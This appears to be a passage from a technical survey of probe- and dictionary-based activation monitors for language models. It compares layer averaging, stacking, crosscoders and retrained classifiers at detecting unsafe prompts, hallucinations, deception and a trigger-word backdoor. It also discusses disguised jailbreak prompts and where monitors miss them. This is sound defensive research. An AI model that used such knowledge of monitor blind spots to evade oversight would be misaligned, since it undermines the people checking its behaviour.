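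Lee and colleagues also trained one linear probe on three joined layers, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth. It scored 0.870, far below the 0.941 of a probe on the middle layer alone. This is hard to explain, since the joint probe's inputs included the middle layer and it used the same strong penalty. Joining layers worked well in tests by CLAP's developers, so this one result is weak evidence against joint readouts.

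A more serious limit is that the texts came from data sets that supply factual and hallucinated versions, and were not written by the model being probed. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. They ranked these answers using the direction from the average factual activations to the average hallucinated ones in the paired texts. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. They tested only this direction, not the full LayerMix, but all five LayerMix probes learn from the same paired texts, so averaging them would probably not have helped. The direction also changed with the data set. The average cosine similarity between data sets was about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories.

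### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose K probes carry the same signal, each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ²·[r + (1 − r)/K]

Increasing the number of layers K shrinks only the part of the error that the layers do not share, so the variance of the average never falls below r·σ².

This formula gives a rough estimate of the correlation r between LayerMix's layers. If their scores are normally distributed and the five layers are equally good, a rise in AUROC from 0.952 to 0.954 implies r of about 0.97. Five layers with independent errors would have reached an AUROC above 0.999. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because the other four layers are weaker than the best one and averaging has to cancel enough error to make up for that. Still, the estimate is consistent with the high correlation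 expected between neighbouring layers that share a residual stream.

Averaging also limits the damage from one badly chosen layer, which gets only a fifth of the weight, but this protection fails when many of the layers are poor. A probe at a quarter of the model's depth scored 0.910, and including all such layers in the average lowered the result to 0.944. Lee and colleagues also got 0.944 when they picked five layers for diversity instead of accuracy.

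However, averaging can't subtract one layer from another. A probe on a layer that holds only noise learns a weight of zero, as in the shared-noise case, so it can't help cancel the noise in other layers.

Stacking is a compromise between averaging and a joint readout. A second small classifier learns how much weight to give each layer's score:

c_1·s_1 + c_2·s_2 + … + c_L·s_L + b

Here s_l is the score from the probe at layer l. The coefficients can be negative, so stacking can subtract one layer's score from another's. In the earlier example, where two layers both predict the label and share most of their noise, averaging lowered AUROC to 0.89, while stacking would reach 0.97, the same as a joint readout. But stacking also fails when the second layer contains only noise, because the probe there gives every text the same score, so there is nothing to subtract.

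### Stacked scores and Geometry-Lite

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested stacking on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. The task, on seven benchmarks, was to detect unsafe prompts from the activations at their last token. Their simpler method fits a linear probe at every layer and stacks the scores.

Geometry-Lite describes each layer by three numbers instead of one. The first is based on the prompt's distances from the average safe and average unsafe prompts, the second on its distances from its eight nearest neighbours of each kind, and the third is the linear probe's score. Geometry-Lite treats each number's values across the layers as a curve and summarises it by 13 features, such as its lowest point, the share of layers on the unsafe side and the total movement from one layer to the next. A logistic regression on these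 39 features classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe.

| Measure | Best single layer | Stacked scores | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all seven benchmarks | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.955 |
| Unsafe prompts caught at 3% false alarms | 56.4% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Unsafe prompts caught at 1% false alarms | 34.1% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| AUROC, three hard benchmarks | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
| Caught at 1% false alarms, hard benchmarks | 20.0% | 18.7% | 20.6% |
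| AUROC, benchmark left out of training | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

Geometry-Lite did little better than plain stacking, but its features help show where the signal is. The seven features that describe how far the curve lies on the safe or unsafe side gave an AUROC of 0.954 alone. Adding features for movement between layers and the curve's shape raised this by 0.001. So a prompt looks unsafe mainly because many layers score it as unsafe, which suits averaging. LOTUS also gained almost nothing from the changes between layers. However, Geometry-Lite measures movement in scores that already predict the label, so it would miss a layer that is useful only for cancelling noise.

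The quality of each layer's score mattered more than the number of layers. When Sim and Park replaced the linear probes with the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activations, the stack of all layers scored 0.911, below the best single probe.

Part of the gain over one layer may come from weak regularisation. Sim and Park's per-layer probes had a penalty a thousand times weaker than LayerMix's. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned models, strengthening the penalty by that factor raised the best single-layer probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957, a larger gain than LayerMix ever got from extra layers. Combining many probes can cancel noise that a stronger penalty would have kept out of a single probe. The best penalty depends on the data, so only rerunning Sim and Park's experiment with stronger regularisation could show how much of the 0.013 gain would remain.

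### Votes, anomaly scores and selected layers

Separate probes have also beaten a joint readout in vision-language models. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, wanted these models to abstain from answering when they had misread text in a picture or video. They trained a small neural network on each layer and took a majority vote of the five that did best on validation data. The joint readout was a single network trained on all layers.

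Yao and colleagues measured the share of correct decisions, where a decision is correct if the model answers when it is right and abstains when it is wrong. The vote averaged 75.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72.7% on Gemma3-12B, compared with 72.8% and 66.9% for the joint network. The vote scored higher on all four data sets with both models. But they give no matching average for the best single layer, so the result favours separate training over joint training without showing that five layers beat one. The vote also transferred poorly. After training on a set of charts, maps and web pages, the Qwen version averaged 53.7% on the other three data sets. Five yes-or-no votes can also produce only six totals, so a developer can't finely adjust the threshold, which is a drawback for monitors with strict limits on false alarms.

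Some detectors learn without any examples of bad behaviour. EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt named one group of people and to follow an unreliable rule when it named another. The detectors saw only easy questions with normal behaviour and then had to flag the unreliable answers on hard ones. The best of them that needed no data from the test set measured, at each layer, how far the activations lay from the normal average:

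distance at layer l = √[(h_l − μ_l)ᵀ·Σ_l⁻¹·(h_l − μ_l)]

The vector μ_l is the mean of the normal activations and Σ_l is their covariance, so a deviation counts for more in directions where normal activations vary little. Combining the distances from all layers raised AUROC from 0.635 for the average layer to 1.000 on questions about city populations, and from 0.821 to 0.988 on questions about hemispheres. On a test of logical inference between sentences, AUROC rose only from 0.546 to 0.568.

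These gains look larger than LayerMix's partly because the baseline is the average layer rather than the best one. With another detector on the population questions, the average layer scored 0.697 but layer 13 scored 0.971. Combining layers could also make detection worse. When EleutherAI added estimates of how strongly each attention head affects the answer, AUROC on the inference test was 0.794 for the average layer but 0.468 for the combination. Without labelled anomalies, a developer can't tell which layers to leave out. In EleutherAI's follow-up work, every detector did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B except on arithmetic. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) also reports results that vary strongly with the model and the task.

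Sentinel, a detector of harmful prompts, uses separate probes only to choose layers. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe at each layer and recorded how well it recognised harmful prompts disguised in sixteen ways, such as with an opening line that calls the text fictional. They started with the most accurate layer and added layers whose patterns of successes and failures differed enough from those of the layers already chosen. They then trained a joint classifier on the activations of the chosen layers, which in Qwen3-4B were 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24 and 31.

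Different layers failed on different disguises. In Qwen3-4B, the early layers recognised most of the prompts with the "fictional" opening, while the last layers missed most of them. Replacing the chosen layers with a second-choice set lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.3%. Sentinel was also harder to evade than a single-layer version, but Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of one good layer on the same ordinary tests. The training data were also narrow, contrasting 1,000 texts derived from explicit images with 1,000 descriptions of home life. On a mixed collection that included tweets and synthetic texts, the Qwen3-4B version flagged nearly everything and had an AUROC of 0.601.

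### Why the studies disagree

Reported gains from extra layers range from about 8 points of F1, for SIREN, to roughly zero in the tests of Bakker and Louizos. Some of this spread comes from the choice of measure. If safe and unsafe scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.941 means catching 63% of unsafe prompts at a 3% false-alarm rate, and 0.954 means catching 69%. The 7.7-point gain that Sim and Park measured at this rate is therefore close to what their small gain in AUROC implies. By the same calculation, LayerMix's AUROC gain of 0.002 means catching about one more hallucination in every hundred at a 1% false-alarm rate. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic counted missed attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, so the clear improvement it found may correspond to a difference in AUROC that would look negligible.

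Measurements become noisy at very low false-alarm rates, though. On Sim and Park's hard benchmarks, stacking caught slightly fewer unsafe prompts than a single layer did at a 1% false-alarm rate. The results varied by six to nine points between models and runs, so this reversal is weak evidence against stacking.

Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement. Stacking gained 0.018 on the hard benchmarks and 0.013 on all seven. Under the normal model, both gains reflect the same relative reduction in error, and the gain on the hard benchmarks is larger only because the starting score was lower. If LayerMix's five layers had started from 0.80 with equally correlated errors, averaging would have added about 0.003 instead of 0.002.

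A shift between training and test data has a larger effect on the gain from stacking. When Sim and Park left a benchmark out of training, stacking scored 0.047 higher than a single layer, more than twice the gain expected from the single layer's lower score alone. The gain was 0.130 on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, but only 0.013 on BeaverTails. They had chosen the single layer using the other six benchmarks, and for some models it may have been a poor choice for the new one. In Qwen3-1.7B, the single layer scored 0.600 on WildJailbreak and the stack scored 0.905. Combining layers is a sensible precaution against choosing a poor layer, but it can't help if the probes at every layer have learned the wrong distinction from the training data, as LayerMix's pilot on model-written answers suggests.

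The number of training examples matters mostly for joint readouts. This may partly explain why Anthropic gained from reading all layers and Bakker and Louizos did not. CLAP also trailed LayerMix by less as the data sets grew.

An effect of the classifier type can also be mistaken for an effect of depth, as may have happened with SIREN. The classifier type matters little on LayerMix's data, where replacing the linear probe on the best layer with a neural network changed AUROC by at most 0.002.

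The next table matches each result to the closest of the four toy cases.

| Result | Closest toy case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | Independent noise, but with errors correlated at about 0.97 | Averaging helps very slightly |
| Stacked scores and Geometry-Lite | Independent noise, partly correlated | Agreement between layers carries the signal, and changes add almost nothing |
| TACIT | Independent noise, partly correlated | Averaging gives most of the gain |
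| Vote in vision-language models | Independent noise | Separate probes beat a joint network |
| EleutherAI's anomaly detectors | Independent noise on some tasks | Combined distances beat the average layer, perhaps because a few good layers dominate |
| Sentinel | Both bits, with the labels reversed | Different layers miss different disguises |
| Bakker and Louizos | Independent noise, with nearly identical errors | Linear probes on all layers match one layer |
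| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Independent or shared noise | A joint readout helps, but there is no average to compare it with |
| SIREN | Unclear | The layers and the classifier changed together |

Sentinel fits the "both bits" case if a prompt counts as harmless only when neither of two layers shows anything wrong. Separately trained probes can handle this if the alarm threshold is low enough for one layer to trigger it. But if one of five layers scores near 1 and the other four score near 0, the average is only about 0.2. A monitor for disguised requests might therefore work better using the highest score, though it would raise more false alarms.

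No result clearly needs shared noise or the "exactly one bit" case to explain it. However, LayerMix, Sentinel and the vote were very unlikely to detect either, because they drop layers that don't predict the label by themselves.

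## Learning features for one layer or for the whole network

A probe can read learned features instead of raw activations. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, each layer computes 768 numbers per token. A sparse autoencoder can turn these into tens of thousands of features, nearly all of them zero on any given token. This adds no information, but a single feature may correspond to a recognisable property, such as violence, which makes that property easier to learn from few examples. But the probe loses any information the autoencoder leaves out. What is left out depends on the autoencoder's training objective, which developers usually choose before they know what a monitor will have to detect.

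### The local and the end-to-end loss

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the features z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU(E·h_l + b_e)

ĥ_l = D·z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The usual training loss is local:

local loss = ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + φ·(z_1 + z_2 + …)

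The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active on each token, and φ sets the balance between the two terms.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that this loss puts weight on the wrong features. A feature that explains much of the variation in the activations lowers the squared error a lot, even if the rest of the network ignores it. They instead trained the dictionary to preserve the network's output. Their loss compares the next-token probabilities ŷ that the network computes from the reconstruction with the original ones, y:

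end-to-end loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ·(z_1 + z_2 + …)

The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two directions, u and v. Variation along u has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on the output, while variation along v has a standard deviation of 1 and determines the output completely. If a dictionary has room for only one direction, the local loss favours u, because leaving out u adds 100 to the average squared error and leaving out v adds only 1. The end-to-end loss favours v, because only v affects the output. The better dictionary for a monitor therefore depends on whether the monitor needs u or v.

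Monitors may well need directions like u. For instance, the activations of Jiao and Anderson's guard models contained information about unsafe tool use that did not show in the models' answers. An end-to-end dictionary could drop such information, much as layers do in information collapse.

### The comparison on GPT-2

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries of 46,080 features on GPT-2 small with each of the two losses, and with a third that adds a downstream term, explained below. They measured the damage to the model's predictions as the rise in its cross-entropy loss from 3.139, the value without a dictionary. The table shows the average number of active features per token for dictionaries that do similar damage, with the rise in loss in brackets.

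| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.145) | 27.5 (0.144) | 36.8 (0.125) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

At layer 6, the local dictionary needed two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end one to preserve the predictions equally well. Over the whole data set, it used about 26,000 features, compared with 22,000 for the end-to-end dictionary and 15,000 for the one trained with the downstream term. Enlarging the local dictionary or doubling its training data did not noticeably narrow the gap. Many of the local features therefore seem to describe variation that has little effect on GPT-2's predictions.

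This is good evidence that the two objectives select different features, but it doesn't show which features make a better monitor. Braun and colleagues judged the dictionaries by how well they preserve next-token predictions, which is what the end-to-end loss optimises, and did not train a classifier on the features.

### Reaching the same output by another route

The end-to-end dictionary reconstructed the activations of every later layer much worse than the local one did, even though the model's predictions were about equally good with either. This can happen because many different activations lead to the same output. Suppose the prediction depends only on the sum of two numbers in a layer, and their true values are 3 and 1. A reconstruction of 0 and 4 gives the same prediction, so the end-to-end loss is zero, but the squared error is 9 + 9 = 18. Training can end up at any reconstruction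 with the same sum, which may be why end-to-end dictionaries trained from different random starting points learned quite different features, while local ones learned similar features each time.

To keep the later layers close to their original state, Braun and colleagues added the downstream term, which penalises errors in every layer after l:

[β/(L − l)]·(‖ĥ_(l+1) − h_(l+1)‖² + … + ‖ĥ_(L−1) − h_(L−1)‖²)

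In the example, the residual stream would carry the wrong values 0 and 4 into the next layer, where the new term would penalise them. With this term, reconstruction errors in later layers were almost as low as for the local dictionary, and the features were again similar across random starting points. The dictionary still needed only about half as many active features at layer 6. It could drop variation at layer 6 that later layers erase, but had to preserve most of what they keep. This looks like a sensible compromise for a monitor, since the new term would still reward reconstructing a property that persists in the residual stream, even if the model doesn't act on it.

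End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training in these experiments, and the difference can be far larger in practice. A developer can train many local dictionaries on one stored set of activations, but end-to-end training has to run the model's later layers at every step. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that collecting activations for six dictionaries at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much computation for end-to-end training as for local training.

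Karvonen got most of the benefit with less compute. He trained dictionaries on the local loss and switched to a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, this preserved the model's predictions at least as well as using the mixture throughout at three of four sparsity levels. Even a rank-2 change to the weights of a finished local dictionary, a very small correction, gave more than half of the improvement. Much of the damage that local dictionaries do to predictions therefore seems to come from an easily corrected error, and less of it from having learned the wrong features.

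Better predictions didn't reliably mean more useful features. Karvonen also ran a set of tests called SAEBench. One of them, sparse probing, measures how well single features identify a known concept. The short fine-tuning stage clearly improved sparse probing for autoencoders with a ReLU encoder, but made them worse at removing misleading correlations from a classifier. For TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. Dictionaries trained on the mixture throughout did notably worse on several other tests, including one that checks whether features separate related attributes of the same thing. He suggests this may be because end-to-end training has to process the tokens of a text together, while local training can shuffle them. His mixture also includes the reconstruction error at the dictionary's own layer, so these results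 may not hold for Braun and colleagues' pure end-to-end loss.

### Crosscoders

An end-to-end loss covers the later layers, but the dictionary still reads only one. A crosscoder reads several layers and reconstructs them all from one shared set of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as

z = ReLU(E_1·h_1 + E_2·h_2 + … + E_L·h_L + b)

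ĥ_l = D_l·z + b_l, for every layer l

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the total length of its decoder vectors, ‖D_1,i‖ + … + ‖D_L,i‖, so it is larger for features that contribute to more layers.

Before the ReLU, each crosscoder feature is a weighted sum of activations from several layers, like the score of a joint linear readout. A crosscoder can therefore learn, without labels, to subtract one layer from another. In the shared-noise case, an early layer contains n and a later one contains s + n. A dictionary for the later layer receives only the sum. A crosscoder can describe both layers with one feature for n, which appears in both, and another for s, which appears only in the later one. It computes s by subtracting the early layer from the later one, the same subtraction a monitor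 would need. (This ignores the ReLU, which would require separate features for positive and negative values.) However, the reconstruction loss would give little weight to s if s varied much less than other things in the activations.

A feature can involve several layers in two ways. It can persist because the residual stream carries it onwards after one layer computes it, or several layers can each compute part of it. Lindsey and colleagues give an example with five consecutive layers. Two features are present in all five, and a third, formed from those two, is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries for each layer would contain 13 features in total (5 + 5 + 3), while an ideal crosscoder would contain three.

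If a feature persists across layers, a monitor can probably read it from one layer, although averaging over several might remove some noise. A feature that several layers form jointly may give more reason to read several layers, but one can still be enough because the residual stream adds up the layers' updates. If layers 10 and 11 each add half of a feature in the same direction, the residual stream after layer 11 contains the whole feature, even though neither layer's own update does. A probe on the residual stream would miss part of the feature only if it read too early, or if a later layer removed one part before another layer had added the rest.

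Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. But it needed about twice as much training computation to reach a given loss. Most features peaked at one layer and weakened, often gradually, on either side of it, and their directions drifted from layer to layer. Some features lasted through the whole model while their directions changed quickly. They describe the work as preliminary and caution that gradual growth doesn't prove that several layers form a feature together, because one layer could create it and the next could amplify it.

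If directions drift, a single dictionary applied to every layer should have trouble following features. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with the same encoder and decoder for all layers. It treats each layer's activations as a separate training example, so its objective is local even though it learns from every layer. The researchers expected a feature, once active, to stay active in later layers. Over millions of tokens, features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. Features were active at more layers in larger models.

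Drift could explain this, because a shared dictionary represents a feature as a different one when its direction changes between layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift by transforming each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates, and found much the same pattern. But they applied the same transformation to every feature in a layer, while each feature in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder drifted in its own way.

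### Factorised crosscoders

Crosscoders themselves may use fewer layers than they seem to. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured S_l, the average relative change in a feature's activity. They then computed

functional coherence = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_L) / (largest S_l)

This measure is 1 if a feature depends on one layer and L if it depends equally on all L layers. Features of standard crosscoders with eight input layers averaged only about 2. The same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder vectors gave more than 7, so Lindsey and colleagues' plots of decoder lengths may make features seem to depend on more layers than they do.

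The low functional coherence may be reasonable for a persistent feature, although Demou and colleagues treat it as a failure. If eight layers contain the same information, an encoder can read it from one and a decoder can still use it to reconstruct all eight. Low functional coherence is a problem mainly if a feature's evidence is scattered across layers, or if combining layers would make the reading less noisy.

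Their own design makes two changes. It builds the weight for dimension j, feature i and layer l from three smaller sets of matrices, as the trace of A_j·B_i·C_l, so that layers share parameters. It can also mask each layer's input with probability p during training while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct every layer, which penalises features that depend on only one layer. The table gives average F1 in per cent for single features used to identify the classes in six tasks, such as sentiment, news topic and programming language.

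| Model | Sparse autoencoder | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

This is the closest available comparison between local and cross-layer features as classifiers. The factorised crosscoder leads by 9 to 17 points, probably because its shared parameters make it learn more features that match human concepts. The lead doesn't seem to come from depending on more layers. In Pythia-410M, factorisation alone left functional coherence near 2, and adding masking roughly doubled it, but masking lowered F1 in all four models. Better reconstruction doesn't explain the lead either, since the sparse autoencoder reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations more accurately than either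 factorised version.

The test also differs from monitoring. None of the six tasks concerns safety, and a monitor can combine many features instead of relying on one. Each model and variant had only one training run.

### Cross-layer transcoders and parameter decomposition

Autoencoders and crosscoders describe activations, while a transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input of a layer's multilayer perceptron and predicts the output through a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write this as

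z_l = JumpReLU(E_l·h_l)

m̂_l = D_(1→l)·z_1 + D_(2→l)·z_2 + … + D_(l→l)·z_l

where m̂_l approximates m_l, the output of the multilayer perceptron at layer l, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The loss adds up ‖m̂_l − m_l‖² over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. A cross-layer transcoder could suit a monitor because its features at layer l can be computed from that layer alone, although their training took later layers into account. The monitor would then get features with a wide objective without having to read several layers.

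Ameisen and colleagues replaced every multilayer perceptron in an 18-layer model with its transcoder approximation. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, more often than with transcoders trained separately for each layer. The test set excluded prompts on which the model gave the correct token a probability of 80% or more. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement may reach its answer by a different mechanism from the original model's. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end dictionaries carry a similar risk.

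Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights into components instead of describing the activations they produce. Shi and colleagues list it as a family of methods separate from probes, sparse dictionaries and transcoders. None of the studies discussed here uses such components in a monitor.

### Learned features as detectors

The best evidence on learned features in monitors comes from dictionaries trained on one layer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained a dictionary of about half a million features on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took each feature's maximum over the tokens of a text, kept roughly the thousand features whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a linear probe to them. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions,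 and the sentiment of film reviews. These probes did better than probes on raw activations. Describing the task in a prompt and probing the raw activations that followed worked better still, when there was enough computation for another pass through the model.

Part of the advantage may come from taking the maximum over tokens. Tillman and Mossing summarise results from other researchers, who found little or no benefit from sparse autoencoders without this step. The maximum suits learned features. If a feature responds to threats, its maximum indicates whether a threat occurs anywhere in the text, whereas the largest value of a raw activation that mixes many properties is hard to interpret.

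Learned features have not shown a clear advantage for detecting deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared raw activations of Gemma-2-27B with sparse autoencoder features at the same layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. On most data sets and with most kinds of probe, the features scored about the same as the raw activations or slightly lower. They improved some probes in one setting, which the paper calls harm-pressure. These results are consistent with the autoencoder preserving most of the signal without making it easier to read, but they cover only one layer of one model.

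In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) looked for features that influence deception. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, then asked for it, and counted a refusal to reveal the word as deceptive. Using transcoders trained separately on each layer, they identified 112 related features by hand and changed the activity of the ten most common ones. Reducing the activity of these features made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it. Increasing their activity made it hide the word in 21% of cases where it would otherwise have revealed it.

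These results are weak support for a deception monitor. Lim and colleagues trained no detector, and keeping a secret on instruction is quite different from misleading the user. The intervention was very strong. To push down a feature with activity x, they changed its activity to x − 5x = −4x, whereas switching the feature off would set it to 0. Pushing the features up also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been hiding the word, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

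Only one of these studies used cross-layer features to look for hidden misbehaviour. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examined a 33-million-parameter model trained to write stories normally but repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger word. At each neuron of the multilayer perceptrons, the study identified the crosscoder feature with the largest input and measured how much the other features contributed. These contributions were unusually large on the trigger and on some tokens of the hostile phrase, even though the crosscoder had never been trained on text with the trigger. The paper presents this as an initial finding and gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't test whether a single-layer dictionary would have shown the same thing.

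We found no study that compares local, end-to-end and cross-layer features as safety monitors. Such a comparison would have to use the same labelled texts, pooling rule and number of features throughout, and count missed cases at a low false-alarm rate. It should also include a joint readout of the raw activations from the same layers. Without one, a crosscoder could beat a single-layer dictionary merely because it had more layers to read, and we couldn't tell whether learning features across layers had helped.

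### Tracing where a probe's signal comes from

Cross-layer features can also help explain an existing probe. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a linear probe's score is the sum of contributions from all earlier layers. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to split these contributions further into features, and traced which features raise the score on a given prompt. They traced the model's next token in the same way and compared the two sets of features.

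They then removed features from Gemma-2-2B and measured the effect on the probe's score and on the next token. For each concept, they used the layer where the average score rose most steeply, which was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
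| Those behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

More than half of the toxicity score came from features that had no visible effect on the choice of the next token. The truthfulness score depended mostly on features that also influenced the next token. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that contributed only to the truthfulness score did not change that score. The steepest rise in that model was at layer 1, which may be a poor place to look for truthfulness.

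Palit and colleagues could also predict a probe's accuracy at a given layer from the shape of its graph of contributing features, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 when using the layer number alone. In layers where probes were more accurate, fewer features had most of the influence. The 0.91 may be somewhat inflated, because they split the data by concept and layer, so the predictor could learn from neighbouring layers of the same concept. The prediction has little direct use for choosing a layer, since a developer who has trained the probes can measure their accuracy. They also did not test whether the graphs help to build a better detector. However, a developer could use the graphs to check whether a probe depends on features for toxicity or for some accidental property of its training texts.

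The toxicity result is also relevant to choosing a dictionary. If much of the information a toxicity probe uses has no influence on the next token, training a dictionary only to preserve the output puts less pressure on it to keep that information. The risk may be smaller than it appears from the table, because the end-to-end loss compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at every position, and a feature can shift those without changing the most likely next token. Until someone tests this on monitors, a local loss or one with the downstream term is the safer choice for detecting things that a model represents but does not act on.

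## Monitors that train the network as well as the readout

A probe on a frozen model, whether it reads one layer or all of them, can use only features the model already computes. Training a monitor end to end also updates layers of the network, so those layers can learn new features.

For a linear probe with output p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights w is (p − y)·h_l. If the network is frozen, training goes no further. In an end-to-end monitor, the gradient with respect to the activations,

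(p − y)·w

continues down into the layers that computed them. Each training step changes those layers so that the activations of harmful texts move along w and those of harmless texts move the other way. Greedy layer-wise training blocks this gradient at the bottom of every block, but the developer of a monitor can choose how far down it goes.

In the "exactly one bit" case, no linear readout of the bits a and b works. A retrained layer, like a small nonlinear probe, can compute

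ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Retrained attention can do something that most probes can't, which is to compare tokens before any pooling. If an agent pays an invoice when the user authorised only a review, a retrained layer can bring the authorisation to the tokens that describe the payment and check whether they match. A probe that scores each token separately depends on the frozen model having already done this.

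Training the network as well as the readout makes a monitor more flexible, but it requires fitting many more weights. One layer of Llama-3.3-70B has over 800 million weights, about 100,000 times as many as a single-layer probe.

### Retraining a copy of the last layers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the last layers of the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family to recognise prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The layers below stayed frozen and shared with the main model. They appended a question about whether the conversation was harmful and trained the copy to predict "harmful" or "not" as the next word. Training used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that human testers had used to get harmful answers from another model.

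They compared this design with linear probes and with separate classifiers built from smaller models of the same family. Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential, so the compute figures in the table are only illustrative.

| Monitor | Added computation, as a share of the main model's | Detection at low false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 0.1% | worse than the smallest separate classifier |
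| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an appended question | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about equal to the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | better with size |

The two monitors with an appended question best indicate what training a layer adds. Both use the same large model and need about the same amount of compute, but the one with a retrained layer performs like a much larger separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found little difference and no clear trend when they retrained the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, and every version performed slightly worse than a fully retrained copy of the main model. One layer may be enough because the layers below have already made most of the relevant information usable, or 70,000 synthetic prompts may have been too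 few for more trainable layers to help.

The partly retrained models also generalised better than expected from their training results. Their loss on data like the training set was about the same as that of much smaller classifiers, but the smaller classifiers did far worse on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to the larger underlying model.

A cheap monitor can also screen traffic for an expensive one. If a fraction f of harmless prompts goes on to the second stage, the cost is

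cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

With a full-size classifier as the second stage and f = 5%, the total computation is 5.1% of the main model's for the moving-average probe and 9.25% for the retrained layer. The retrained layer generally performed better as a first stage, but the probe was the best choice when the total had to stay below 5%.

These results don't show how well the monitors would withstand attacks aimed at them, since the human testers had been attacking other classifiers. The study also didn't include a probe that reads all layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found that such a probe stopped about as many attacks in a fixed test set as fine-tuned classifiers did, so reading more frozen layers may achieve some of what retraining one layer does.

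### Adapters trained together with the probe

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the gradient reach many layers while training few weights. It leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + c·B·A

Here c is a fixed scale. A rank-16 adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 262,000 trainable weights, compared with 67 million weights in the matrix.

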